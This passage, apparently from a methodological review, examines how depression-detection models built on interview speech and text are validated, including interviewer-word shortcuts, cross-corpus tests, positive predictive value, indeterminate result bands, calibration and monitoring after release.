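A fixed protocol can itself reveal the label to a model, although it should make it harder for the model to use anything except the participant's behaviour. In DAIC-WOZ, a hidden person chooses what the virtual interviewer, Ellie, says from only 191 options. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained models on Ellie's words alone and compared them with models trained on the participants' words.

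One type of model had an average F1 across the two groups of 0.88 when it used Ellie's words and 0.85 when it used the participants'. Another type scored 0.84 with Ellie's words and 0.72 with the participants'. The evaluation set had only 35 people, so the first difference may amount to a single person, but Ellie's words alone should have carried very little information about who was depressed.

Burdisso and colleagues traced the effect to a few questions in the second half of the interview. Ellie asks whether participants have ever had a diagnosis of depression, and those who say yes hear follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now". The model can learn to predict a high PHQ-8 score from these follow-ups alone. It then detects a history of treatment, which is related to current depression but different from it, and would miss people who have never sought help.

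In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in the Androids Corpus, where human interviewers were told to say as little as possible. One type of model scored an F1 of 0.98 using the interviewers' words and 0.79 using the participants'. The model relied on questions about family, work and the past week. The study doesn't establish why these questions differed between patients and other participants, but an interviewer who knows or suspects that someone is a patient may unintentionally ask different questions.

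The results on separate test sets were less consistent. In DAIC-WOZ, one type of model did slightly better with the words of Ellie, the interviewer (0.62 against 0.59), while the other did better with the participants' words (0.68 against 0.53). Some of the very high scores may come from choosing the best of several models on the same small set of people.

Lin tested language models that had not been trained on the corpus labels. Using only the interviewer's words, they reached a median AUC of 0.59, slightly better than chance. Follow-up questions therefore reveal something about the participant even without such training, and a model trained on a particular corpus may learn to exploit the questions in its script much more.

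People who record themselves answering a fixed prompt on a phone don't have this problem, because no interviewer reacts to them. Controlled collection can remove differences in microphones and rooms, but it doesn't prevent all shortcuts, and an adaptive interview can add another. Researchers who run interviews should remove the interviewer's words and voice before training, keep interviewers unaware of who is a patient where possible, and record ill and well people in the same rooms during the same period. They also need to run the interviewer-only test, because a model that uses only the participant's answers can still pick up the topics the interviewer chose to pursue.

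## Testing in a different setting from the one that supplied the data

Testing a finished model in another setting can expose shortcuts that nobody thought to check for. Few researchers have tested depression models this way, most of the test groups were small, and several tests that sound external were not run in a different setting.

### Designing the test

Before scoring anyone in the new setting, the developer should freeze everything that affects the result: the model, the audio processing, the quality gate and the threshold for a positive result. Even choosing only the threshold after seeing the new labels uses information that a clinic won't have. For example, the 71% that Abramenko and colleagues report is the highest level that sensitivity and specificity can both reach on the recordings being scored. To set that threshold, a clinic would already have to know who is depressed. The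 test recordings also came from the same collection as the training recordings, so the 71% doesn't show how well the model works elsewhere.

The test setting should match the intended use. A tool meant for general practice should be tested on unselected patients who record on their usual devices and have a diagnostic interview. A public research corpus is cheaper and still useful, but a poor result there may only reflect a difference in language or type of interview.

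Developers should report ranking and classification separately, because one can fail without the other. Suppose a model gives depressed people scores around 0.7 and well people scores around 0.4, and flags everyone above 0.55. In the new setting, a different microphone lowers every score by 0.2. The model now flags almost nobody, but it ranks people exactly as before, so its AUC is unchanged and a new threshold would correct the classifications. If the AUC has fallen to 0.5, no threshold will help. A developer who wants to set a new threshold should first publish the result with the old threshold, then choose the new one using some of the local participants and test it on the rest.

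The last principle is to change one thing at a time where possible. Two datasets usually differ in their people, language, equipment, speaking task and labels. If all five differ and accuracy falls, the developer learns that the model doesn't transfer but not why. Recording the same people in two settings on the same day removes most of these differences.

### From one research corpus to another

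Ishikawa and Duke tested two published systems for detecting depression. One uses transcripts from CMDC, a corpus of Chinese interviews, and reached an F1 of about 0.95 on new speakers from that corpus. The other combines sound and text from the Androids Corpus and reached a macro-F1 of 0.955. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for depressed and non-depressed people. Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt both systems, kept each one's rule for turning scores into labels, and used the other corpora only for testing. MODMA and PDCH, in the table below, are also Chinese corpora, and PDCH has Hamilton ratings by clinicians instead of a yes-or-no label.

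| System | Tested on | People | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC, text | MODMA | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| CMDC, text | PDCH, Hamilton score of 8 or more | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| CMDC, text | PDCH, 17 or more | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| CMDC, text | PDCH, 24 or more | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| CMDC, text | E-DAIC | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| Androids, sound only | CMDC | 78 | 0.647 | 0.768 |
| Androids, sound only | MODMA | 36 | 0.390 | 0.482 |
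| Androids, sound only | E-DAIC | 275 | 0.250 | 0.518 |

Most of the very low macro-F1 scores seem to occur because the system gave everyone the same label. If a model gives all N people one label and p of them have it, the F1 for that label is 2p/(N + p) and the F1 for the other label is 0, so macro-F1 is p/(N + p). In E-DAIC, 86 of the 275 participants are depressed, and 86/(275 + 86) is 0.238, which is the published figure. The Chinese system therefore almost certainly labelled every American participant depressed.

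On PDCH it seems to have done the opposite and called all 62 patients "not depressed". A model that did so would get the same three macro-F1 scores when 9, 35 and 50 of the patients fall below the three cutoffs. Its macro-F1 would rise from 0.127 to 0.446 as the cutoff gets stricter, although its answers never change. The AUC falls over the same three rows, so the rise in macro-F1 is not evidence that the system works better for severe depression.

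Because the systems gave everyone the same label, the macro-F1 scores mainly reflect a bad threshold. The AUCs are more worrying because they show that a better threshold wouldn't have helped much in most cases. With 275 people, the AUC of 0.518 for sound on E-DAIC is indistinguishable from guessing. The 0.672 on MODMA is higher, but with 36 people it could be off by almost 0.2 either way.

The one clear success is the Androids sound model, which trained on Italian speech and ranked Chinese speakers with an AUC of 0.768. Chance could move that figure by about 0.12, so it is well above 0.5, but it is also the best of many results. The same model failed on E-DAIC, possibly because Androids has clinical labels and its two groups differ more sharply than those in E-DAIC. The audit can't confirm this because language, interview and label all changed together. The Androids text model transferred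 badly, but it uses a network trained on Italian, so it should not be expected to work in Chinese or English.

Researchers often compare models by their scores on E-DAIC's official test set, which has 56 people. To check how reliable such rankings are, Ishikawa and Duke trained 96 versions of a depression model with different inputs and learning methods. They ranked the versions once by cross-validation on the other 219 participants and once by their scores on the official test set.

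The version that ranked first in cross-validation came 20th on the test set, and the test-set winner had ranked 41st in cross-validation. No version was in the top three on both. The team then resampled the 56 people 4,000 times to simulate the effect of chance on who ends up in a test set. The winner stayed first in only 32.3% of these samples, and its plausible rank ran from 1st to 19th. Chance isn't the only cause, since the test interviews, unlike the training ones, had no human operator. Still, a lead of a point or two on this test set is very weak evidence of a better model.

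For a more stable reference, the team tested on all 275 participants, leaving out one person at a time and training on the rest. It compared the depression estimates of a general language model, GPT-OSS, with a system that combined those estimates with a trained text model. The combined system had the higher macro-F1, 0.723 against 0.686, but the language model alone had the higher AUC, 0.825 against 0.768. Which is better depends on whether the user needs a ranking (AUC) or a yes-or-no answer (macro-F1), so reporting only one figure can make either system look better.

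In *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2026) trained models on each of two datasets, E-DAIC and a German laboratory study, and tested them on the other. The German study used a smartphone to film 256 people while they watched and responded to emotional material. Half of them had a depressive disorder according to a SCID-5 interview. For both datasets, the models used the same 882 measurements, which software had produced to summarise facial movements, head position and gaze.

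The best model trained on all the German participants reached an AUC of 0.70 on E-DAIC's test set, using video from a preparatory phase in which people mostly watched the screen. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that similarity between the two situations is the main factor in whether a model transfers, and that models trained on passive watching transfer best. Their evidence is thin. When they trained on only 80% of the participants, the AUC for the same phase fell to 0.57. With only 56 people in the test set, either figure could be off by about 0.16.

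The experiment is more useful as a comparison of training labels. The team trained each model twice, once on the SCID-5 diagnoses and once on whether the person scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, and kept the test labels the same. The two sets of training labels disagree for 51 of 255 people, or 20%. Across the seven combinations of phase and task, the average AUC on E-DAIC was 0.62 with SCID-5 labels and 0.64 with PHQ-8 labels, so changing a fifth of the labels made little difference. This fits the theory that random label errors do limited harm in training, but weak models and a small test set could also hide a real difference. The test labels also came from the PHQ-8, which gives the models trained on PHQ-8 labels an advantage unrelated to detecting illness.

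Participants completed the PHQ-8 remotely before they came to the laboratory, and 31 of the 128 people whom clinicians judged to be healthy scored 10 or more. Only one of the 128 reached 10 on the study's PHQ-9, even though it has an extra item. The remote setting may not explain the whole difference, because the controls may have felt better by the time they took the PHQ-9, or the team may have used it to select them. Still, a developer who had used the remote forms as labels would have labelled about a quarter of the healthy group as depressed.

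In the other direction, with training on E-DAIC and testing on laboratory data, most test groups had 13 people or fewer. One model had a perfect AUC of 1.00 but a macro-F1 of 0.33, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer for everyone in an evenly divided group. On the larger group that pooled all participants in the preparatory phase, the AUC was 0.57.

### From clinical calls to personal calls

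Comparisons between corpora can't separate the effect of the setting from differences between the people recorded. *Into the Wild* (Matton, McInnis and Mower Provost, 2019) avoided this problem by studying the same people in both settings. Patients with bipolar disorder carried a study smartphone for six to twelve months, and an app recorded their side of every call. Once a week, a clinician phoned to rate their depression on the Hamilton scale. The team compared these assessment calls with the personal calls each patient made on the same day.

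The models estimated the Hamilton score from the patient's words and timing. For each of 12 test patients, the team trained the models on the other 11 and on 23 other people. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.64 for assessment calls and 0.32 for personal calls.

Much of the difference came from the structure of the interview. People who sleep badly give longer answers to questions about sleep, and the clinicians asked very ill patients more follow-up questions, so longer calls tended to go with higher scores. Words such as "yes", "normal" and "really bad" also helped, because they answered questions about symptoms. When the team removed all features related to call length, the correlation for assessment calls fell to 0.51, and removing word counts as well lowered it to 0.31, about the same as for personal calls. Removing these features hardly affected the results for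 personal calls, where they had carried little information.

Of the 217 features apart from word counts, 21 were significantly related to depression in assessment calls and 11 in personal calls. Only two, the use of words for negative emotion and for anxiety, were significant in both. In personal calls, the speech recogniser also transcribed more "laughter" from people who were more depressed. However, it had not been trained to detect crying, and the team found that it often transcribed crying as laughter or noise.

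The clinician based the Hamilton rating on the assessment call, which gave predictions from that call an unfair advantage over predictions from a chat with a friend some hours earlier. Matton and colleagues also made both tasks easier by leaving out patients with intermediate symptoms and by using only one phone model, because poorer recordings from two older models had impaired speech recognition. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only 12 test patients.

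The team trained a separate model for each type of call and never tested the clinical model on personal calls. Since the two lists of useful features barely overlap, the clinical model would probably have scored below 0.32 on them. The result is a warning for developers who plan to train a model on interviews and then use it on everyday conversation, but the team didn't measure how much accuracy would be lost.

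### From research recordings to routine care

Highmark Health, a US health insurer and care provider, tested a speech model from Ellipsis Health on calls between its members and case managers. Karlin and colleagues analysed 2,007 calls in which the case manager read out the PHQ-9, and removed that part before scoring. Ellipsis, which had already trained the model on its own data, tuned it on 1,336 of the calls and estimated PHQ-8 totals for the other 671 without seeing the answers. At a cutoff of 10, the AUC was 0.81, and sensitivity and specificity were both 72% at the point where they were equal.

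The test was blind but only partly external. The members in the last 671 calls were new to the model, but the organisation, the phone system and probably many of the 46 case managers were the same as in the calls used to tune it. The paper doesn't report how well the model did before Ellipsis tuned it on Highmark's calls, so readers can't tell how much accuracy it loses in a new setting.

The model's text component also processed the case manager's side of the conversation. A case manager who has just heard that someone feels hopeless nearly every day is likely to respond to it later in the call, and the model can use that response even after the questionnaire is removed. Errors in separating the two speakers also affected the removal, so parts of the questionnaire may have remained. A test on the member's words alone would show how much the model relies on the case manager's.

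Most of the calls were with mental health case managers. In the 110 test calls with other case managers, who mainly deal with physical illness, agreement between estimated and actual totals was lower, at 0.46 compared with 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A drop would be expected if the model relies on talk about mental health, but 110 calls are too few to be sure. The paper's AUCs don't resolve this, because they are exactly 0.81 for all 11 subgroups of age, sex, call type and social disadvantage. One of those subgroups has 51 people, so its AUC could easily differ from the overall figure by 0.1 by chance. The most likely explanation is that somebody copied the overall result into every column, so the paper's claim of equal performance across groups is poorly supported.

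The study offers limited evidence about the accuracy of its labels. For 42 calls, the model and the questionnaire differed by at least two levels on the five-level severity scale. Therapists listened to these calls without knowing either result, and they agreed with the model twice as often as with the questionnaire. But the therapists and the model judged the same speech, so the same things, such as a cheerful manner, could mislead both.

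Ordinary medical appointments are a harder setting, since depression is rarely the reason for the visit. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) used audio from 1,108 primary care visits recorded in the Seattle area between 2002 and 2006. PHQ-9 scores were 10 or more for 253 of the patients (23%). The team trained three text models on the transcripts and compared them with GPT-OSS, which was given only an instruction to estimate the risk of depression as an experienced psychiatrist would.

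GPT-OSS did best, with an AUC of 0.774. It had received no labels from these clinics, so the AUC is an external test of how well it ranks patients. The classification figures are less independent because Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using the same visits. At that threshold, the model correctly flagged 187 of the 253 patients with a positive questionnaire and wrongly flagged about 283 others, so about three in five flags were false alarms.

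Ishikawa and Duke had used the same language model on E-DAIC, where its AUC was 0.825. The instructions differed, and the E-DAIC interviews deal with mood, while most of the medical visits did not. The old recordings were also poor, and the software got nearly half the words wrong compared with the manual transcripts, although the team thinks this overstates the problem. Given these differences, a drop of 0.05 is small, and chance alone could explain it. A general model not trained on a particular corpus can't have learned that corpus's shortcuts, which may be why it loses less accuracy in a new setting than the two specialised systems in the audit. Newer language models may do better still.

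The doctor's words alone gave an AUC of 0.743, slightly higher than the patient's words alone (0.736). If doctors talk differently because they already know or suspect that the patient is depressed, the model is partly detecting the doctor's opinion. A screening tool is most useful for patients whose depression the doctor has missed, and its accuracy for them could be much lower. Researchers could test this by measuring accuracy only on visits where the patient's record shows no diagnosis or treatment of depression. The patient's words seem more useful for early warnings. The first 128 word pieces of the patient's speech gave an AUC of 0.675, compared with 0.587 for the doctor's.

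A study can include data from routine care without testing whether a model works in a new setting. Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, analysed five datasets, including recordings of about 200 people from a digital psychiatric intake service. They compared groups of speech features by cross-validation within each dataset and then averaged the results. This method can show that pauses or pitch are informative in many settings, but not that a model trained in one setting works in another, because the direction or size of the effect may differ between settings.

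### Kintsugi's studies against the SCID-5

None of the routine-care studies compared a model with diagnostic interviews. Kintsugi planned to make this comparison for people who record themselves, and registered three studies, each closer to the intended use than the last.

The first enrolled 132 adults in California. Kintsugi randomly assigned them to complete the questionnaires either before or after a SCID interview by video, which makes it possible to check whether filling in a form about symptoms changes how people talk afterwards. However, the audio for the voice tool came from the SCID interview, and people describing their symptoms to a psychiatrist may sound quite different from people chatting about a holiday.

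The second study, the pilot for up to 500 people, fixed this by having participants answer separate prompts on their own devices. Kintsugi aimed for roughly equal numbers of depressed and healthy participants. This balance makes sensitivity and specificity easier to estimate but inflates the positive predictive value.

The third and largest study, the pivotal one, was meant to provide the main evidence for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kintsugi planned to recruit up to 1,000 adults who reported some disruption to their daily lives, such as missed appointments or trouble concentrating. This was sensible, because participants without depression would then have other problems, as many patients in a clinic do. The study excluded heavy smokers and people with voice disorders, a past stroke or certain other neurological conditions, so its results wouldn't apply to them. According to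 Kintsugi's registry entry, the study began in March 2025 and was due to finish that November.

The target was for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 70% for both sensitivity and specificity. If 300 depressed people received a result, the tool would have to flag about 75% of them to meet the sensitivity target. But the main analysis covers only people for whom the clinicians were highly confident of the diagnosis and the tool gave an answer. The first condition removes many borderline cases, and the second can exclude a large number of people. If the tool returns an indeterminate result for 35% of depressed people, the rate that Kintsugi has defended as acceptable, and flags 75% of the rest, it flags only 49 of every 100 depressed people. The plan includes accuracy for all diagnoses and the share of indeterminate results as secondary outcomes, and readers would need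 both.

The registry entries, the model paper by Abramenko and colleagues and Kintsugi's other public statements give no accuracy figures from the three studies. Kintsugi's slides on the FDA's website describe the tool as validated against the SCID-5 in a pivotal study that formed part of its submission, but give no measured sensitivity or specificity. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) reports that the company never got to file that submission. Kintsugi has since closed its commercial operations and released its models, again without SCID-5 results.

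The slides give a hypothetical lower bound of 75% for the sensitivity and specificity of a model in perfect agreement with the SCID-5, based on a kappa of 0.28 for the interview itself. But that kappa comes from the DSM-5 field trials, which didn't use the SCID-5. Agreement between SCID-5 interviewers is much better, so this argument underestimates the best achievable performance and makes a mediocre result look close to it.

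### The missing two-by-two experiment

To compare unsupervised with supervised data directly, researchers would train one model on each and test both models in both settings. The published studies have done only part of this. Matton and colleagues had clinical and everyday speech from the same people but tested each model only in its own setting. Sadeghi and colleagues tested all four combinations of training and test data, but staff or a fixed protocol controlled the recordings in both datasets.

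A clean version of the experiment could record the same people in both settings. Each participant would answer the same kind of neutral question twice on one day, once alone at home on their own phone and once in a clinic with a fixed microphone, in random order. The researchers would divide the participants into a training group and a test group. Everyone would complete a PHQ-9, and the test group would also have a SCID-5 interview. The researchers would then train a "phone model" on the training group's phone recordings and a "clinic model" on its clinic recordings, using the same labels, so that only the recordings differ. Both models should start from a general speech network such as Whisper. Kintsugi's released model would be an unfair starting point because it was already trained on tens of thousands of phone recordings.

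The pattern of the four AUCs would then show what the recording conditions do. The numbers below are invented.

| Phone model on phone audio | Phone model on clinic audio | Clinic model on phone audio | Clinic model on clinic audio | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 | Each model has adapted to its own setting, so training data should come from the place of use |
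| 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.78 | Varied phone recordings produce a model that works in both places |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 | Clean recordings teach the model more, even for use on phones |
| 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.78 | Phone audio loses information, whichever recordings the model learned from |
| 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 | The training group is too small, or the voice says little about depression |

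The last row describes a real danger, since Rutowski and colleagues needed about 20,000 responses before their audio model clearly improved. The test group has to be large too. With 100 depressed and 100 well people, each AUC could be off by about 0.07, nearly as much as the difference between some of these rows. With 400 of each, the margin falls to about 0.03.

A second round would keep the recordings fixed and change the training label from the PHQ-9 questionnaire to the SCID-5 interview. Running the two rounds separately would help show whether a model trained on phone data with questionnaire labels does badly because of the recordings or the labels. A third comparison would give each side the same budget instead of equal group sizes. That budget might cover tens of thousands of phone recordings with questionnaires or several hundred clinic recordings with interviews. This comparison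 would not separate the effects of recordings and labels, but it would help a developer with a fixed budget choose between the two approaches.

Anyone with access to the E-DAIC interviews can already run Kintsugi's public model on them with the threshold frozen. The language is the same and the PHQ-8 is almost the same questionnaire as the PHQ-9, so a fall in AUC would come mainly from differences in the people, the equipment or the style of conversation. The reverse test, training on interviews and testing on self-recorded speech, needs labelled phone recordings, and Kintsugi did not release its audio.

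## Deciding whether to deploy and what to monitor

Before releasing a classifier, a developer has to work out how often its results would be correct among the people who take the test. Kintsugi's earlier voice tool is a useful example because its accuracy and thresholds are public. Among the online volunteers in its study, 69% of those with a positive result scored above the PHQ-9 cutoff. In the general population, a positive result would be correct far less often.

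### What would happen to 1,000 people

*Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* cites a rate of 8.6% for major depressive episodes in the United States. At that rate, 86 of 1,000 people are depressed and 914 are not. With a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%, the tool flags 61 of the 86 depressed people and misses 25. It also flags 242 of the 914 who are not depressed. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are depressed, is therefore 61 / (61 + 242), or 20%.

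These figures are calculated as if the PHQ-9 were always right. The table adds the two interpretations of label error from earlier, in which the voice tracks either the questionnaire result or the illness itself.

| Out of 1,000 people | Published accuracy | Voice tracks the questionnaire | Voice tracks the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 61 | 57 | 69 |
| Depressed and missed | 25 | 29 | 17 |
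| Well but flagged | 242 | 291 | 191 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 16% | 27% |

The calculation assumes that everyone sends a usable recording and gets a definite result, although the tool returned no definite result for about 20% of people in the study. It also assumes that the tool is as accurate in the general population as among volunteers, who may have different phones and a different mix of symptoms.

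The 8.6% probably includes everyone who had a depressive episode in the past year, as US national survey figures usually do, so fewer people would be depressed on the day of the test. If 5% were depressed that day, the positive predictive value would fall to 12%. In a clinic where 20% of patients are depressed, it would be 40%.

### Weighing false alarms against missed cases

At the published accuracy, the tool flags about four people who are not depressed for every one who is. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the clinic would do without the tool.

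Using the tool is better than not screening if finding one depressed person is worth more than four unnecessary follow-ups. Compared with following up everyone, the tool would spare 672 well people an unnecessary follow-up but miss 25 depressed people, which is about 27 follow-ups avoided for each person missed. The tool is therefore the best of the three options only if finding a depressed person is worth between 4 and 27 unnecessary follow-ups. Below that range, not screening is best, and above it, following up everyone is best.

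The decision to deploy depends heavily on the type of follow-up. If it is a PHQ-9, which takes a few minutes, most clinics would probably accept more than 27 unnecessary forms to find one more depressed person, so they should give everyone the form. If it is a 90-minute SCID-5 interview, the 303 people flagged would need about 455 hours of clinician time.

The developers justify the tool by pointing out that clinics screen for depression in fewer than 4% of primary care visits. That figure doesn't measure how much depression is missed, because patients may visit several times a year and doctors also recognise depression without a questionnaire. If a doctor already knows about half of the 86 depressed people, and the tool detects known and unknown cases equally well, it finds about 31 new cases. There are still 242 false alarms, or about eight for each new case.

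A false alarm wastes time and can cause worry, unnecessary treatment or an incorrect entry in a health record. False reassurance can delay care. *FDA Perspective* (Gupta, 2025), a presentation by a manager at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists overreliance on a device, delayed diagnosis and missed crises among the risks of digital mental health diagnostics.

A negative result from the voice tool lowers a person's chance of being depressed from 8.6% to 3.5%, which is useful but doesn't rule depression out. The tool also lacks the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. Kintsugi's team considers the risk from missed cases minimal because the tool only supplements normal care, but that holds only if clinicians keep asking the questions they would have asked without it.

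### Triage, self-check or monitoring

**Triage before a clinician.** A clinic can reduce false alarms by giving the PHQ-9 to everyone the voice tool flags. The table compares this with giving everyone the PHQ-9, again for 1,000 people of whom 86 are depressed. It assumes the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 88% each.

| Procedure | Forms to fill in | Depressed people found | Well people flagged | Positive predictive value |
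|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 for everyone | 1,000 | 76 | 110 | 41% |
| Voice first, if it tracks the questionnaire | 348 | 54 | 78 | 41% |
| Voice first, if it tracks the illness | 260 | 61 | 23 | 73% |

If the voice only predicts how people fill in the form, the tool saves paperwork, but the clinic finds 22 fewer depressed people and its positive results are no more reliable. If the voice predicts the illness itself, the clinic finds 15 fewer but avoids most of the false alarms. A clinic can't know which is true until someone compares the tool's results with diagnostic interviews.

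In Kintsugi's published study, volunteers were alone and answering a prompt. Grace Chang, the company's founder, told an FDA committee that the tool would instead run in the background of telehealth visits, call-centre calls and recorded appointments, according to the FDA's transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Chang also called the tool "language-agnostic", but the model card for the released *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* limits it to recordings of a single voice speaking English.

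She described the tool as "invisible to the patient", which could make patients trust it less. In *A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction*, Norbury, Fairs and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 people who had sought mental health support from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Most (71%) were at least somewhat interested in voice-based tools, but privacy, security and control over their recordings were among the conditions they mentioned most often. The participants came from an online research platform and were comfortable with technology, so other patients may be more reluctant. Clinics should tell patients about the analysis and let them refuse it.

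**Self-check.** People who test themselves at home are more likely than average to suspect they are depressed, so they may resemble Kintsugi's volunteers. Among those volunteers, positive results were correct 69% of the time, but 25% of people with a negative result scored at or above the PHQ-9 cutoff. If home users are similar, a self-check would wrongly reassure about a quarter of the people it cleared, and no clinician would be there to notice. An app could reduce this harm by suggesting an assessment after a positive result and never telling anyone they are well.

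Continuous monitoring produces more false alarms than a single test. If a tool with a specificity of 73.5% tested a well person once a week and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in four weeks would be 1 − 0.735⁴, or 71%. In practice, the tool would tend to misclassify the same voices every week, so fewer people would get false alarms, but some would get them repeatedly.

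Monitoring also requires a model to detect changes within one person, which is harder than detecting differences between people. The German voice diaries predicted worsening barely better than chance. Kintsugi's model card nevertheless lists continuous monitoring as an intended use. Gupta suggests that developers of monitoring devices may need to follow patients over time and show that the device reliably detects clinically meaningful changes.

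### Setting the indeterminate band

A wider indeterminate band can make a tool look more accurate while it finds fewer people. In the opening example of ten people, the tool flagged everyone who scored above 0.55 and found three of the four depressed people, for a sensitivity of 75%. Suppose the developers give no answer for scores between 0.25 and 0.68. Five people then get an indeterminate result, including two who are depressed. The tool flags the other two depressed people, so its sensitivity among people who get an answer rises to 100%, but it now finds only two of the four.

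The tuning software that Kintsugi released with its model leaves indeterminate results out when it calculates sensitivity and specificity. Developers can cap the share of people who get no answer, and the examples use caps of 20% and 35%. So anyone comparing two tools should also ask what share of all depressed people each one flags, including those with indeterminate results.

The indeterminate band also means more questionnaires. Chang told the committee that patients with an indeterminate result should fill in the paper questionnaire. Suppose 35% of patients get that result, whether or not they are depressed, and the tool has 75% sensitivity and specificity for the rest. Of 1,000 people, 350 get an indeterminate result and 190 are flagged, so 540 still need a questionnaire. This group includes 72 of the 86 depressed people. The tool would spare the other 460 people the form, but it would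 miss the 14 of them who are depressed.

By default, the released model places every recording at one of three levels of depression, so a clinic that wants an indeterminate band has to set it up.

### Separate checks for men, women and older people

A single threshold can produce different error rates for men and women. In a group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, if 86 of each were depressed, Kintsugi's earlier tool would miss 35 of the depressed men and 22 of the depressed women. It would wrongly flag 147 men and 284 women. A lower threshold for men would find more of the depressed men but also raise more false alarms among men. Developers can choose that threshold on one part of the data and test it on another.

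Equal treatment has more than one meaning. If depression is less common among men and the tool has the same sensitivity and specificity for both sexes, a positive result will be correct less often for men. Developers have to decide which kind of equality matters most for the intended use, and publish the figures for the other kinds too.

Age groups need to be narrow enough to reveal differences in performance. Norbury and colleagues found similar AUCs for people under 35 (0.826) and people 35 or over (0.848), but the older group includes both mid-career workers and pensioners. Kintsugi's study divided people at 60 and found a clear difference.

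### Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no results

If a model is calibrated, about 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% chance of depression have it. Clinics can then choose their own threshold. If finding one depressed person is worth k unnecessary follow-ups, a clinic should follow up everyone whose probability is above 1/(1 + k). For k = 9, the threshold is 10%.

Norbury and colleagues, most of whom work at the British company thymia, built such a model with data from 30,135 people. Participants read a text aloud and described their mood over the past two weeks. Neural networks used the sound, timing and words of their speech to predict whether each symptom of depression and anxiety was present. A Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, combined these predictions with information about which symptoms tend to occur together to estimate each symptom's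 severity and the probability of each condition. The team used data from 6,325 other participants to calibrate the final probabilities.

In a separate test set, the AUC for depression was 0.842 and the expected calibration error was 0.018. This error means that when people were grouped by predicted probability, each group's average prediction differed from the share labelled positive by about two percentage points on average. The labels came from participants' own reports, so the probabilities are estimates of self-reported depression rather than of a clinician's diagnosis. The AUC covers only 1,489 of the 2,431 people in the test set. If the others were mostly borderline cases, the model would do worse in a clinic.

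Norbury and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 to illustrate how the model might work in screening. They report that a positive result multiplied the odds of depression by 4.7 and a negative result multiplied them by 0.46, which together imply a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 87%. A threshold of 0.5 gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, but the researchers note that missed cases usually matter more in screening, so a lower threshold would be better for this purpose.

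Calibration doesn't automatically carry over to a population where depression is rarer. About 30% of the test participants were positive. If depressed and well people sound the same elsewhere and only their proportions change, a developer can correct the odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of depression in the new population / odds in the old one)

A predicted probability of 50% means odds of 1. Where 8.6% of people are depressed, the corrected odds are 1 × (0.094 / 0.429), or 0.22, which is a probability of 18%. Without this correction, a clinician would overestimate the person's risk almost threefold.

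The Bayesian network also lets clinicians disconnect individual symptoms. If a patient sleeps badly because they are caring for a sick relative, the clinician can disconnect the sleep symptom, and the model recalculates the probability. This would also help with the sleepless new parent, but perhaps only partly, because a tired voice may also have raised the model's estimates of low mood and poor concentration, and disconnecting sleep leaves those estimates in place.

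### What to monitor after release

Software updates can change the recordings a model receives even when the model stays the same. A phone update may alter noise suppression, or a new version of the app may compress files differently. Developers should keep a fixed set of reference recordings and run them through the whole system after every software change. If the scores differ from earlier runs, something in the processing has changed. To test the phones, developers can play the reference recordings through a loudspeaker and record them on common phone models after each major update.

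Developers should also track the share of people flagged, given an indeterminate result or rejected for poor audio, broken down by phone model, operating system, age and sex. If the tool normally flags 30% of 1,000 weekly recordings, chance will rarely move that figure by more than about four percentage points, so a jump to 36% just after an update would need investigation. With dozens of groups to watch, narrower limits would produce false warnings almost every week.

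A higher share of positive results can also mean that more of the tool's users are depressed, for instance because a clinic has started offering it to patients on a waiting list. Developers can't distinguish this from a technical fault using scores alone, so they need to repeat the diagnostic interviews on a sample of users. If clinicians assess only the people the tool flags, they learn how many positive results are correct but not how many depressed people the tool misses.

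The interviews have to include many people with negative results. In the general-population example, 3.5% of people with negative results are depressed, so 100 interviews would identify three or four cases, too few for developers to notice if the rate had doubled. With 400 interviews, they would expect about 14 cases at the original rate and 28 at double the rate. Developers can reduce the number of interviews by giving a larger group the PHQ-9, interviewing mainly those with high scores, and weighting the results to correct for that selection.

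Speakers at the FDA committee's meeting disagreed about how well monitoring can work. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Leo Anthony Celi and Almog Hilel of MIT wanted developers to let independent researchers test their systems continuously. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research said that systems that keep changing are nearly impossible to evaluate, especially with the FDA's limited staff. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that developers should analyse changes in performance before authorisation as well as after it. The speakers were mainly concerned with generative AI such as chatbots. A voice classifier with fixed weights is much easier to retest, provided that developers treat every retrained version as a new model.

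Developers should write the rules for stopping before release, when they have less to lose by making them strict. For example:

- Pause the tool if an update changes the scores of the reference recordings by more than an agreed amount.
- Stop giving results on a phone model if its share of positive results stays outside the limits for two weeks without an explanation.
- Withdraw the tool from a group of patients if interviews show that its sensitivity for them is below the agreed minimum.
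- Review every case in which a patient has a crisis soon after a negative result, and pause the tool if the clinician relied on that result.

Someone outside the sales team should have the authority to apply these rules.

### What regulators require

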